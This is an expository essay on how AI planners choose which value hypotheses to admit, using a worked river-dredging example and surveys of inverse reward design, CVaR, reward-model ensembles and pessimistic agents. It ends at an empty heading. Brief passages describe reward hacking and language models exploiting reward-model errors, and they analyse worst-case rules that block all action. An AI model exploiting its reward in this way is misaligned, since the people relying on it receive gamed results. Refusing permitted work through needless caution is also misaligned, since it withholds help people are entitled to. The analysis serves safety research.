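# Credibility cutoffs and improbable catastrophic value hypotheses

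## What a cutoff on value hypotheses decides

An AI system that acts for people is usually uncertain about what they value. One way to handle this is to give the system many value hypotheses, each a complete guess at how good or bad every outcome is for those people, and to assign each a probability. The system compares its options under these hypotheses before acting. Because there are endlessly many conceivable hypotheses, some of them bizarre, someone has to decide beforehand which ones count. A rule that decides this is a cutoff, and the hypotheses that pass it form the admitted set.

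Setting a cutoff is hard because some improbable hypotheses correctly identify a grave harm that nobody thought to mention, while others attach enormous stakes to something almost nobody would think twice about. If a system tries to do well even under the worst hypothesis it admits, a strict cutoff can exclude the correct hypothesis, and a lax one can let the extreme guess determine the whole decision.

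### Why a system would hold several hypotheses

The simplest approach is to write down one objective and treat it as the truth. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that this becomes dangerous as systems grow more capable. Human preferences are too complex to write out in full, so the written objective is only an approximation. Under conditions they specify, an advanced agent pursuing a fixed objective over outcomes provably tends toward catastrophe, while random or simple behaviour stays safe. Writing an objective good enough to avoid this would take a prohibitively large amount of information. The agent in the theorem maximises its approximation without allowing for error, and holding several value hypotheses is a way to allow for it.

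Researchers study such systems through assistance games, in which a human and a robot share a goal that only the human knows. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) restate the three principles behind these games: the robot's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and it learns about them from human behaviour. They also prove that the robot always stays under the control of a perfectly rational human, but stays under the control of a human who reasons well only within limits only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about what the human wants. Since real people reason within limits, a robot must model this uncertainty to stay under their control.

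Assistants can also work with large sets of hypotheses, at least in a game. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft without telling it which house they had in mind. There were more than 10^400 possible houses, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than twenty possible goals. With a simulated player, the assistant cut the player's actions from about 200 to 158 and built about 27% of the house itself. When it made the walls too tall and the player broke one block, it inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks. But every correct block earns 1 point and every wrong one loses 1, so a mistaken guess does little harm and no single hypothesis can attach enormous stakes to one move, unlike in planning where decisions can destroy things.

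### What evidence does to the probabilities

The posterior probability of a hypothesis is the probability it has after the system has taken the evidence into account. For two hypotheses that exhaust the possibilities, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* gives the standard formula, Bayes' rule:

$$p(H_1 \mid E) = \frac{p(E \mid H_1)\,p(H_1)}{p(E \mid H_1)\,p(H_1) + p(E \mid H_2)\,p(H_2)}$$

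Here p(H₁) is the probability of H₁ before the evidence E, and p(E | H₁) is the probability of E if H₁ is true. Suppose a planner gives two hypotheses a probability of 0.5 each, then sees a record of residents' past choices that is nine times as probable under the first as under the second. The posteriors are 0.9 and 0.1.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes a robot that repeats this update after every human action. The likelihoods depend on an assumption about how the human would behave in general, so a wrong model of people distorts every posterior. In one example from Benavoli and colleagues, a questionnaire forces a person to choose between two things she finds incomparable. She may choose differently next time, and she will then look irrational to the machine.

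Under the formula, a hypothesis that starts at probability 0 stays at 0 whatever happens, so one struck off the list at the outset can never come back. A hypothesis can come back if the system instead reapplies the cutoff to the posteriors.

Evidence can also favour one hypothesis over another only if they predict different evidence. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot whose designer wrote its reward function, the numerical score it pursues, with grass and dirt in mind. The robot then meets lava. A reward function that penalises lava would have produced the same behaviour on grass and dirt as one that ignores it, so the paper treats the two as equally likely. Hypotheses about grave harms that nobody listed tend to be in the same position, with experience counting neither for nor against them.

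### Four hypotheses about a river

Suppose an AI system is planning works on a river. It can dredge the whole channel (A), carry out partial works (B) or change nothing (C). It has four value hypotheses after considering all its evidence.

| Value hypothesis | Posterior probability | A: full dredging | B: partial works | C: no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dredging brings a large benefit | 0.90 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
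| 2. Dredging brings a smaller benefit | 0.098 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| 3. Dredging destroys something precious that nobody listed | 0.001 | −10,000 | 6 | 0 |
| 4. Any disturbance of a river is an immense wrong | 0.001 | −1,000,000 | −1,000,000 | 0 |

Option C is worth 0 on every hypothesis by stipulation, which puts all four on one scale.

An option's expected value is the average of its values under each hypothesis, weighted by the hypotheses' probabilities. For A the sum is 9 + 0.686 − 10 − 1,000, or about −1,000.3. For B it is 5.4 + 0.49 + 0.006 − 1,000, or about −994.1. Option C has the highest expected value, at 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this averaging is equivalent to planning with one reward function, the mean of them all. A system that averages its hypotheses once and then optimises is therefore optimising a single fixed objective, which is what worries Marklund and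 colleagues.

The worst-case rule ignores the weights and selects the option whose lowest value across the admitted set is highest. A similar rule in economics comes from Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's 1989 work, which Hill (2018) surveys in *Decision under Uncertainty*. Their decision maker holds a set of probability distributions and ranks each option by its lowest expected value across the set. The agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) scores each policy by its worst result over a set of possible environments. When the set has one member, the score is an ordinary expected value.

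In the river case, the option the worst-case rule selects depends entirely on which hypotheses the cutoff admits. For comparison, the last column gives the option with the highest expected value over the same hypotheses.

| Admitted set | Worst value of A | Worst value of B | Worst value of C | Worst-case choice | Expected-value choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 7 | 5 | 0 | A | A |
| 1, 2 and 3 | −10,000 | 5 | 0 | B | B |
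| 1, 2 and 4 | −1,000,000 | −1,000,000 | 0 | C | C |
| All four | −1,000,000 | −1,000,000 | 0 | C | C |

The two rules agree in every row, but for different reasons. If we leave out hypothesis 4 and shift probability from hypothesis 3 to hypothesis 1, expected value favors full dredging again once hypothesis 3 falls below about 0.00038. The worst-case rule favors partial works however small that probability gets, as long as hypothesis 3 remains admitted. This rule ignores excluded hypotheses and counts admitted ones in full, so an admitted hypothesis with a probability of 0.001 affects the outcome as much as one with a probability of 0.90.

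If all four hypotheses keep their original probabilities, but disturbing the river is a loss of 1 instead of 1,000,000 under hypothesis 4, maximizing expected value favors partial works. The worst-case rule still selects C, because −1 is less than 0. Under this rule, a hypothesis can block action just by putting every active option slightly below doing nothing.

Hill describes a rule, going back to the economist Leonid Hurwicz, that scores an option by a weighted average of its worst and best values, with fixed weights. With all four hypotheses admitted, this rule still ranks C first unless the weight on the worst value falls below about one in 100,000.

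### The two errors

Most people who look at the table will, I suspect, feel drawn to B.

It keeps most of the benefit and avoids the harm in hypothesis 3, but no probability threshold makes the worst-case rule select it. A threshold above 0.001 excludes both improbable hypotheses, which gives A, while a threshold of 0.001 or below includes both, which gives C. Because hypotheses 3 and 4 are equally probable, a rule that depends on probability alone cannot admit one and exclude the other without breaking the tie arbitrarily. Making the probabilities slightly unequal would not solve the problem. If hypothesis 3 had probability 0.0011 and hypothesis 4 had 0.0009, a threshold of 0.001 would separate them correctly, but only by luck, since the same threshold would admit the wrong one if the two figures were swapped.

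Because the cutoff either admits a hypothesis or excludes it entirely, a small change in probability can also change the plan sharply. Suppose the threshold is 0.00102, so the system excludes hypotheses 3 and 4 and plans to dredge. Then a new survey comes in that is half as probable under hypothesis 2 as under the other three. The posteriors move to about 0.946, 0.052, 0.00105 and 0.00105. Both improbable hypotheses now pass, and the plan switches from full dredging to no change at all. This happens even though the survey only weakened hypothesis 2 and did not favor hypothesis 3 or 4 over hypothesis 1.

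A cutoff can fail in two ways. It can miss a tail harm, which is a grave harm that only improbable hypotheses predict. This happens when the cutoff excludes a hypothesis that correctly predicts the harm and the system then causes it. In the river example, the system does this if it dredges when hypothesis 3 is true. The opposite failure is domination, in which one improbable hypothesis determines the choice whatever the others imply. Hypothesis 4 dominates as soon as the worst-case rule admits it, and the rule would still choose C if the benefit of partial works under hypothesis 1 rose from 6 to 6 million. Under expected value, a benefit above about 1,110 would outweigh hypothesis 4, but with ordinary benefits the choice is still C.

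Hypotheses 3 and 4 both override the majority, but only hypothesis 4 counts as a case of domination. This is because hypothesis 3 rules out full dredging, but the choice between partial works and no change still depends on the other hypotheses, whereas hypothesis 4 rules out everything except inaction, here and on every other river.

Others have described both kinds of error. Weirich, in *Risk's Place in Decision Rules*, discusses a procedure by Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin that ranks probability assignments by how well the evidence supports them, discards those below a threshold, and applies a worst-case rule to the rest. He calls the danger of discarding the correct assignment epistemic risk, and distinguishes it from the risk of a bad outcome. The procedure fixes how cautious the agent is about outcomes, but the agent still chooses how much epistemic risk to take. For a value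 cutoff, that risk is missing a tail harm. On domination, Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, call an outcome fanatical when an ethical theory with little credence has an outsized effect on the overall verdict. Fanaticism, a related term, is the general view that any tiny probability of a large enough gain or loss outweighs a certain moderate one.

The evidence does not settle where the cutoff should be. Hill reports that, under the economists' worst-case rule, one of two agents with the same values is more averse to uncertainty exactly when the set of possibilities it admits contains the other's. In his extreme example, an urn holds black and white balls in unknown proportions. An agent that admits every possible proportion would rather bet on black from an urn with 1 black ball and 99 white ones than from the unknown urn. Narrowing the set to proportions between 0.4 and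 0.6 removes this absurd preference, but the agent's choices cannot show whether the narrowing reflects better information or simply more tolerance for uncertainty. Whoever sets the cutoff for a river planner therefore also decides how much caution the residents get, which is itself a question about what the residents value. The pessimistic agent in Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) has an explicit parameter for this, the share of its belief that the admitted models must cover.

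Hypotheses 3 and 4 both have probability 0.001, so calling 3 sensible and 4 far-fetched is likewise a judgement that does not come from the probabilities. The difference might lie in how each probability was reached. Hypothesis 3 may have started low, with no relevant evidence since, while hypothesis 4 may have started higher and become less probable because people build bridges and harbours without remorse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a similar proposal for sets of prior probabilities, which would remove extreme priors that made the observed evidence extremely improbable, though it adds that nobody has yet worked out the details. Such a test might keep hypothesis 3 and remove hypothesis 4. It would not remove a version of hypothesis 4 on which disturbing rivers is an immense wrong that people have not yet noticed, because that version fits their behaviour.

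The prior probabilities also rest on judgement. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects to assistance games on the ground that the gap between "is" and "ought" applies to the prior over utility functions, so facts about what people do cannot alone determine which values belong on the list or how much weight each starts with. Calling a hypothesis "far-fetched" can also be unkind to the people who believe it. Szabo and Modgil let the credence in an ethical theory stand for the share of people who endorse it. On that reading, one resident in a thousand sincerely holds hypothesis 4, and a cutoff that removes it overrules that minority.

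The system should give hypothesis 4 a probability below 0.001 if there are reasons to think it that far-fetched, but not because the resulting decision is unwelcome. The probabilities in the table already take the evidence into account, so lowering one for that reason would make it reflect a judgment about the decision instead of a belief about values. The reduction would also have to be large. Under expected value, hypothesis 4 stops blocking partial works only when its probability falls below about six in a million, some 170 times lower than it is now. If its stakes were a thousand times higher, its probability would have to fall below about six in a billion.

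## Inverse reward design and the worst case over sampled reward functions

The river planner was given four hypotheses and a probability for each. A working system needs a source of hypotheses, and one is the reward function its designers write. In 2017 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design, which treats that written reward as evidence about the true one. The method computes a posterior over possible true rewards, draws a sample of reward functions from it, and applies the worst-case rule to the sample. The sample is the admitted set, so its size acts as an implicit cutoff.

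### From a written reward to a sample

Suppose a robot moves around a map. A path ξ has features φ(ξ), such as the number of steps on grass. A reward function is a list of weights w, and the path is worth w·φ(ξ). The designer writes weights w̃ while thinking of a training environment M̃. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she is fallible but competent, meaning that she is more likely to write w̃ the better the behaviour it produces in M̃ is by the true weights w*.

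$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\right]\right)$$

The expectation runs over the paths that a robot optimising w̃ would take in M̃, and β sets how close to optimal the designer is. Bayes' rule turns this likelihood into a posterior over w*.

The exact calculation is usually intractable because it sums over every reward the designer might have written, and finding how each would have performed means solving a separate planning problem. "Inverse Reward Design" uses two approximations. The first replaces the full sum with a finite sample of alternative rewards. The second treats the designer as having given β demonstrations with the feature totals her reward produces in training, then applies inverse reinforcement learning, a standard technique for inferring a reward function from demonstrated behaviour.

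### Lavaland

"Inverse Reward Design" tests the method on a grid with four kinds of terrain: target, grass, dirt and lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map was 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The outcome measure was the fraction of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell.

In two easy versions, the robot had direct indicators for terrain. One version introduced lava only after training. The other modelled reward hacking, where a system exploits a flaw in its score. It gave the robot two sensors that agreed in training, but one registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. Two harder versions hid the terrain type and gave the robot only 50 numbers for each cell. The designer intended rewards of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, but forgot lava. She either fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of the safe terrains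 or built a classifier for them and attached rewards to its output.

The robot that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than one that optimised the written reward literally. When the designer fitted her reward directly to the raw numbers, the results nearly matched the easy versions. With the classifier, every method did worse, partly because the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava cell for the target.

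This is good evidence about harms that nobody listed, but not about improbable ones. Reward functions that penalise lava remain as probable as the written one, and if they make up half of the posterior, the chance that none of ten samples penalises lava is 1 in 1,024. Lavaland contains nothing like hypothesis 3 in the river example, the hypothesis, with a probability of 0.001, that dredging destroys something precious.

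Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids unfamiliar lava. They expect the posterior to be most useful for deciding what to ask the designer. They also warn against expecting the method to work unless the prior puts weight on something close to the true reward. If the robot perceived terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no reward function in its list would come close, in which case drawing more samples would not help.

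### One minimum or many

There are two ways to take the worst case over sampled weights w₁, w₂ and so on. The planner can look for the worst sample for a path as a whole, or it can look for the worst sample separately at every step s_t:

$$\max_\xi \min_i\; w_i^\top \phi(\xi) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \max_\xi \sum_{t} \min_i\; w_i^\top \phi(s_t)$$

The step-by-step version is more cautious because a different sample can supply the minimum at each step. Suppose a plan dredges two reaches of a river. The reaches are worth −5 and +6 under one hypothesis, and +6 and −5 under another. The whole plan is worth +1 under both, so a planner that takes a single minimum over the whole plan goes ahead. A planner that takes the minimum at each step scores the plan at −10 and rejects it. In effect, it has added a hypothesis that was never in the sample, in which both reaches are worth −5.

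*Inverse Reward Design* reports that the step-by-step version was substantially more robust in an initial comparison, and attributes this to its needing less from the sample. Taking one minimum per path requires a single sampled reward function that has the worst case right for every type of terrain at once, whereas the step-by-step version can take the warning about lava from one sample and the warning about another terrain from a different one. Suppose there are three unfamiliar terrains, and each sampled reward function has an independent one-in-ten chance of penalizing each of them. Among 100 samples, at least one will almost certainly penalize any given terrain. The probability that a sample penalizes all three is 0.001, so only about 9.5% of sets of 100 samples would include one that does.

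### Where to put zero

Unlike expected value, the worst-case rule needs a common reference point, because it compares numbers from different hypotheses. Adding a constant to every option's value under one hypothesis raises every option's average by the same amount, so the expected-value ranking doesn't change, but the worst-case ranking can change completely. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with two actions. If we shift the features so that the second action scores 0 under every sampled reward function, the planner will take the second action unless the first scores above 0 under every sample.

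The river example has the same weakness. Its values set "no change" to 0 under every hypothesis. We can instead set full dredging (A) or partial works (B) to 0 without changing any difference between options within a hypothesis. All four hypotheses remain admitted.

| Option fixed at 0 | Worst value of A | Worst value of B | Worst value of C | Worst-case choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full dredging | 0 | −4 | −10 | A |
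| B: partial works | −10,006 | 0 | −6 | B |
| C: no change | −1,000,000 | −1,000,000 | 0 | C |

The option set at zero wins. With zero at B, hypothesis 4 (any disturbance of a river is an immense wrong) no longer affects the choice, because it rates A and B equally and gives C an enormous gain, which a minimum ignores. This seems to avoid domination by an improbable hypothesis, but as the first row shows, no improbable warning can change the choice if the default is already the harmful option.

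*Inverse Reward Design* tests three reference points. The first fixes the value of the starting state at 0, so the robot tends to stay put when its samples disagree sharply. The second fixes the average features from training at 0, so the robot falls back on behaviour resembling training. The third measures each path against all the paths available under the same sample, by subtracting a constant that reflects the total reward on offer. The training average did best in Lavaland, which the paper attributes to the similarity between the training and test maps, and it expects the right choice to vary with the situation. For a river, the starting state is option C, and the rest of this section fixes its value at 0. Comparing the size of one hypothesis's units with another's is a separate problem, which belongs with limits on how much a hypothesis can weigh.

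### The number of samples is a cutoff

A hypothesis with posterior probability p turns up at least once among N independent samples with probability

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

A hypothesis with probability p = 0.001 has about a 9.5% chance of appearing among 100 samples and about a 63% chance among 1,000. The chance is even when N is roughly 0.69/p, so 100 samples work like a blurred threshold near 0.007 and 1,000 samples like one near 0.0007. An engineer who picks N to save computing time therefore also sets roughly how improbable a catastrophic hypothesis can be and still be likely to enter the worst-case calculation.

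In the river example, the planner selects C whenever the sample contains hypothesis 4, B when it contains hypothesis 3 but not hypothesis 4, and A when it contains neither.

| Samples | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 81.9% | 8.6% | 9.5% |
| 693 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| 1,000 | 13.5% | 23.3% | 63.2% |
| 2,000 | 1.8% | 11.7% | 86.5% |
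| 5,000 | under 0.1% | 0.7% | 99.3% |

The chance that the planner chooses B, the option most people would probably want, peaks at about 25% with 693 samples. At that point, the planner is twice as likely to do nothing as to choose B. About 3,000 samples would give a 95% chance of including hypothesis 3, but the same chance of including hypothesis 4.

The blur is also a defect in itself, because two planners with the same posterior and the same 1,000-sample budget can disagree about whether to dredge a river, depending on the random seed. A fixed threshold would at least give both planners the same answer.

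### A minimum with no cutoff

The obvious way to stop depending on the draw is to admit everything. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, give a rule of this kind. Their agent finishes a task and leaves the world in some final state s′, where others will then have to live and act. The agent has a finite set 𝒱 of value functions, each of which gives the future return that someone could expect from s′, and a probability P for each. One version of the agent adds the expected value of these functions to its own reward. Another adds the minimum over every value function that has non-zero probability:

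$$\min_{V \in \mathcal{V}:\, P(V)>0} V(s')$$

The authors suggest that using the minimum over the value functions may be desirable for avoiding rare disasters. In their example, several agents want to play with a doll in turn, and each loses 1 point for every step it takes. An agent using the expected value leaves the doll close to most of the others, while an agent using the minimum leaves it where the furthest agent has the shortest walk. Here the minimum looks like fairness, because each agent stands to lose only a few steps. The authors acknowledge that different agents may gain rewards on very different scales, and that they have not addressed how to obtain a realistic distribution over value functions.

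A cutoff of "non-zero probability" excludes very little. The exponential in inverse reward design is always positive, so no written reward can reduce a hypothesis's probability from a positive value to 0. A planner that combined the two methods would therefore admit the same hypotheses before and after seeing the evidence, and would make the same choice. Only a change to the finite list of hypotheses could change that choice, so the list would act as the cutoff.

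Taking the minimum also prevents opposed extremes from offsetting each other. Suppose we add a fifth hypothesis to the river example, on which disturbing a river is worth +1,000,000, and give it a probability of 0.001, taken from hypothesis 1. Under expected value, it offsets hypothesis 4. Partial works (B) score about 5.9, full dredging about −0.3 and no change (C) 0, so the ordinary hypotheses again determine the choice and B wins. Under the minimum, C still wins because the fifth hypothesis adds only a gain. C would win even if the fifth hypothesis were a thousand times more probable than the fourth.

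We could also write the same fifth hypothesis with A and B at 0 and "no change" at −1,000,000. All three options would then have a worst value of −1,000,000, so the rule would rank them equally. The two hypotheses that carry 99.7% of the probability don't affect this tie, although one more point of loss in either extreme hypothesis would break it.

Cancelling under expected value is also fragile, because C ranks first again if hypothesis 4 is only about six in a million more probable than its opposite. But expected value at least allows the two hypotheses to offset each other, which taking the minimum does not.

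### Averaging the worst tail

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the average over the worst share *a* of outcomes. If *a* is 1%, we rank the hypotheses from worst to best for a given option, take the first 1% of the probability, and average the option's value over it. CVaR equals the expected value when *a* is 100% and approaches the minimum as *a* shrinks.

Researchers took this up for uncertain objectives some years ago. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, averaged over the worst models in an agent's belief, which covered both rewards and how the environment behaves, and found the resulting agent overly cautious in an option-pricing task. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, mixed the tail with the average. Their method, BROIL, selects the policy π that maximises

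$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\psi(\pi,R)] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}[\psi(\pi,R)]$$

Here R is the uncertain reward function and ψ measures performance, either as the policy's return or as its margin over the demonstrator's return. Setting λ = 1 gives the expected value, and λ = 0 gives the average over the tail only. The mixture is intended to avoid the absurd behavior that can result when a planner considers only improbable outcomes, such as a self-driving car never merging onto a busy motorway.

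Brown and colleagues first tested the method on an ageing machine with four stages of wear. At each stage the agent could replace parts or do nothing. Doing nothing had a low average cost, but the cost distribution had a tail that lengthened as the machine aged. The agent sampled 2,000 reward functions and looked at the worst 1% (α = 0.99). It never replaced parts with λ = 1, and with λ = 0 it always replaced them in the last stage and sometimes in the two stages before. Intermediate values of λ produced policies that gave up a little expected value for a large improvement in the tail.

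In a second test the agent saw one demonstration on a grid with red and white cells. The demonstrator seemed to prefer white, but gave no guidance for the far corner, where the shortest way out ran through red. With 2,000 samples from the posterior and CVaR measured over the worst 5%, BROIL beat two older methods on both expected return and CVaR. One of these, a worst-case method by Umar Syed and colleagues, plans against the most unfavourable reward function, even one that the demonstration contradicts. It always avoided red, but its strong push to match the demonstrator made it move erratically, and it did not always leave quickly.

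These are small problems, and none contains a hypothesis like number 4. In the grid test, Brown and colleagues scaled every sampled weight vector to the same length, so no reward function could have stakes a million times larger than the rest. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extended the same objective to tasks with continuous movement and unknown dynamics by evaluating each batch of experience under all the sampled reward functions. It did not change how the objective treats extreme hypotheses.

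### How much weight a hypothesis can gain

Take a hypothesis with probability p. The worst share a of the probability can contain at most p of it. Averaging over that share means dividing by a, so the hypothesis ends up with a weight of at most p/a, whatever its stakes. For options with values x₁, x₂ and so on across the hypotheses, this gives

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_a = \min_{q}\sum_i q_i x_i \quad\text{where}\quad 0\le q_i\le \frac{p_i}{a},\quad \sum_i q_i = 1$$

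*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) states the general version, in which the least favourable reweighting can raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1/a. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same identity to guard against errors in a model of the environment, and notes that the limit applies to a whole trajectory, not to each step. CVaR is therefore more like taking a single minimum per path in Lavaland than taking a minimum at each step.

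At a = 1%, hypotheses 3 and 4 can each rise from 0.001 to a weight of 0.1. For partial works, hypothesis 4 takes its 0.1 and hypothesis 2, the next worst, fills the remaining 0.9:

0.1 × (−1,000,000) + 0.9 × 5 = −99,995.5

Full dredging has a CVaR of −100,994.4 and no change has a CVaR of 0, so CVaR picks C. Changing a would not help, because CVaR never exceeds the expected value, and the expected values of A and B are about −1,000 and −994. The same argument applies to BROIL at every λ.

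CVaR does improve on the worst-case rule when the stakes are ordinary. If disturbing the river is a loss of only 1 under hypothesis 4, the worst-case rule still blocks all works, whereas CVaR at 1% values partial works at 4.4 and selects them. CVaR also responds to tail harms at much lower probabilities than expected value does. With hypothesis 4 excluded, expected value returns to full dredging once the probability of hypothesis 3 falls below about 0.00038, but CVaR at 1% does so only below about 0.000002.

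The multiplier applies equally to hypothesis 4, which we would rather exclude. Under expected value, hypothesis 4 stops blocking partial works when its probability falls to about six in a million. Under CVaR at 1%, its probability must fall below about five in a hundred million. The cap p/a limits a hypothesis's weight but not its stakes.

Sampling also brings back the earlier problem. With 100 samples, the worst 1% is one sample, so CVaR is the sampled minimum. With 2,000 samples, the worst 1% is 20 samples, and a single copy of hypothesis 4 among them lowers the CVaR of partial works to about −50,000. The chances of A, B and C are then the same as in the 2,000-sample row of the table above.

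### The quantile ignores the tail

Value at risk, a close relative of CVaR, is a quantile. The 1% quantile of an option is the highest value that the option reaches with at least 99% probability. Brown and colleagues rejected value at risk, partly because optimising it is computationally intractable in general and partly because it ignores how bad the outcomes below the quantile are, including rare catastrophes.

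In the river example, hypotheses 3 and 4 together have a probability of 0.002, well inside the ignored 1%. The quantile is 7 for full dredging, 5 for partial works and 0 for no change, so the planner chooses full dredging.

The quantile is itself a cutoff, although its definition doesn't list any excluded hypotheses. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, proves that maximising a quantile is the same as applying the worst-case rule to a well-chosen set of possibilities. If a set covers 99% of the probability, an option has at least a 99% chance of doing as well as its worst value on that set, so this worst value cannot exceed the 1% quantile. Conversely, the possibilities on which the option reaches its quantile cover at least 99% of the probability, and its worst value among them is no lower than the quantile. The worst value on the most favourable set therefore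 equals the quantile.

Because of that last phrase, we can exclude only one of the two improbable hypotheses in the river case at a level of 0.15%.

| Criterion | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | −1,000.3 | −994.1 | 0 | C |
| CVaR, worst 1% | −100,994.4 | −99,995.5 | 0 | C |
| Worst case | −1,000,000 | −1,000,000 | 0 | C |
| 1% quantile | 7 | 5 | 0 | A |
| 0.15% quantile | −10,000 | 5 | 0 | B |

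The 0.15% quantile selects B because it drops hypothesis 4 and keeps hypothesis 3. The two are equally probable, and the quantile drops hypothesis 4 because that hypothesis lowers the score most, not because it is far-fetched. If the immense loss were the real danger and the smaller one the delusion, the quantile would drop the real danger. It also selects B only within a narrow range, choosing C below 0.1% and A from 0.2%.

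### Ensembles of reward models

More recent work on uncertain rewards concerns language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on people's comparisons of answers and then train the language model to score well on it. Language models learn to exploit errors in the reward model, so some researchers train several reward models and combine their scores. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the usual ways of combining them are limits or approximations of one formula for the effective reward of an answer:

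$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

In this formula β controls the pessimism and is unrelated to the β for the designer's skill. As β grows, the effective reward approaches the mean of the models. As β shrinks, it approaches the minimum, which discards everything in the distribution except the lowest value.

Unlike CVaR, the formula does not cap how far a hypothesis's weight can rise, because the weight grows exponentially with the loss. If we score partial works on the river with β = 100,000, hypothesis 4 has a probability of 0.1% but a weight of about 96%, compared with 10% under CVaR at 1%. As with CVaR, the effective reward can never exceed the mean, so this formula also selects C at every β. Hahami and colleagues suggest CVaR as the more robust alternative where rewards have heavy tails and estimates of the exponential average become unstable, but their argument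 is theoretical and they do not test the suggestion.

*Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies CVaR to a posterior over both the reward model and the environment's behaviour. It discusses standard reward models that an agent can update efficiently as data come in. This approach suits uncertainty that experience reduces, but experience so far has given no information about the lava in Lavaland or the precious thing in the river.

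Reward-model ensembles are also very small. According to Hahami and colleagues, a typical one has 3 to 10 members, and with five members even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%. If ten members were independent draws from the posterior, a hypothesis with probability 0.001 would be among them about 1% of the time, and the worst 10% would be a single model. In practice the members are not quite independent, since developers usually train them on much the same data, and earlier work cited by Hahami and colleagues found that they can share failure modes. If the people comparing answers never considered a harm, all ten models are likely to miss it.

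## The pessimistic agent, which keeps hypotheses until a share of belief is covered

An ensemble of ten reward models will almost never contain a hypothesis with probability 0.001. Cohen and Hutter avoid this dependence on sampling by ignoring limits on computation. Their idealised agent assigns a probability to every hypothesis in a very large class and computes exactly which ones to admit. Its designers set the cutoff as a share of its total belief, β, and give it a mentor, a trusted person or policy that it can hand decisions to. The cutoff and the mentor allow Cohen and Hutter to prove a result about harms that nobody listed.

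### How the agent fills its admitted set

Each hypothesis in this design is a world-model, which assigns probabilities to the agent's next observation and reward, given the history so far and the action it takes. A world-model therefore combines a value hypothesis with a theory of how the world works. All rewards lie between 0 and 1.

At every step the agent updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule and ranks the world-models from most to least probable. It goes down the list, adding models to the admitted set until their total probability exceeds β. Then it applies the worst-case rule to that set:

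$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_\pi \; \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V^\pi_\nu$$

Here π is a policy, 𝓜^β is the admitted set, and V is the discounted average future reward π would earn if world-model ν were true. Cohen and Hutter call an agent with β = 0.95 "95% pessimistic".

This differs from a fixed probability threshold because the bar moves with the rest of the belief. If an agent spreads its belief evenly over 2,000 hypotheses, each has probability 0.0005, and a threshold of 0.001 would admit none of them. With β = 0.95 the agent admits about 1,900. The moving bar also makes the river planner steadier. Earlier, a survey that only weakened hypothesis 2 pushed both improbable hypotheses over a threshold of 0.00102 and switched the plan from full dredging to nothing. Under the coverage rule the same survey adds an improbable hypothesis to the admitted set only if β happens to lie between about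 0.9979 and 0.998 or between about 0.99895 and 0.999. (Splitting a hypothesis into many less probable variants lowers the rank of each, a difficulty that comes up again with rules for ignoring small probabilities.)

To apply this agent to the river example, we have to rescale the example's values to between 0 and 1. We assign 0.5 to "no change", add 0.05 for each point of benefit, and assign 0 to every loss of 10 points or more. We can treat each figure as the reward the option would earn at every later step.

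| Value hypothesis | Posterior probability | A: full dredging | B: partial works | C: no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Large benefit | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 2. Smaller benefit | 0.098 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 3. Dredging destroys something precious | 0.001 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 4. Any disturbance is an immense wrong | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The squeeze removes hypothesis 4's enormous stakes, but the worst-case rule never depended on them, and so far the trap is the same as before. With β below 0.998, the planner admits hypotheses 1 and 2 at most and dredges the whole channel. With β at 0.999 or above, it admits all four and leaves the river alone. In between, it admits only one of the two improbable hypotheses, chosen by an arbitrary tie-break, so it does either partial works or nothing.

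### When the agent asks its mentor

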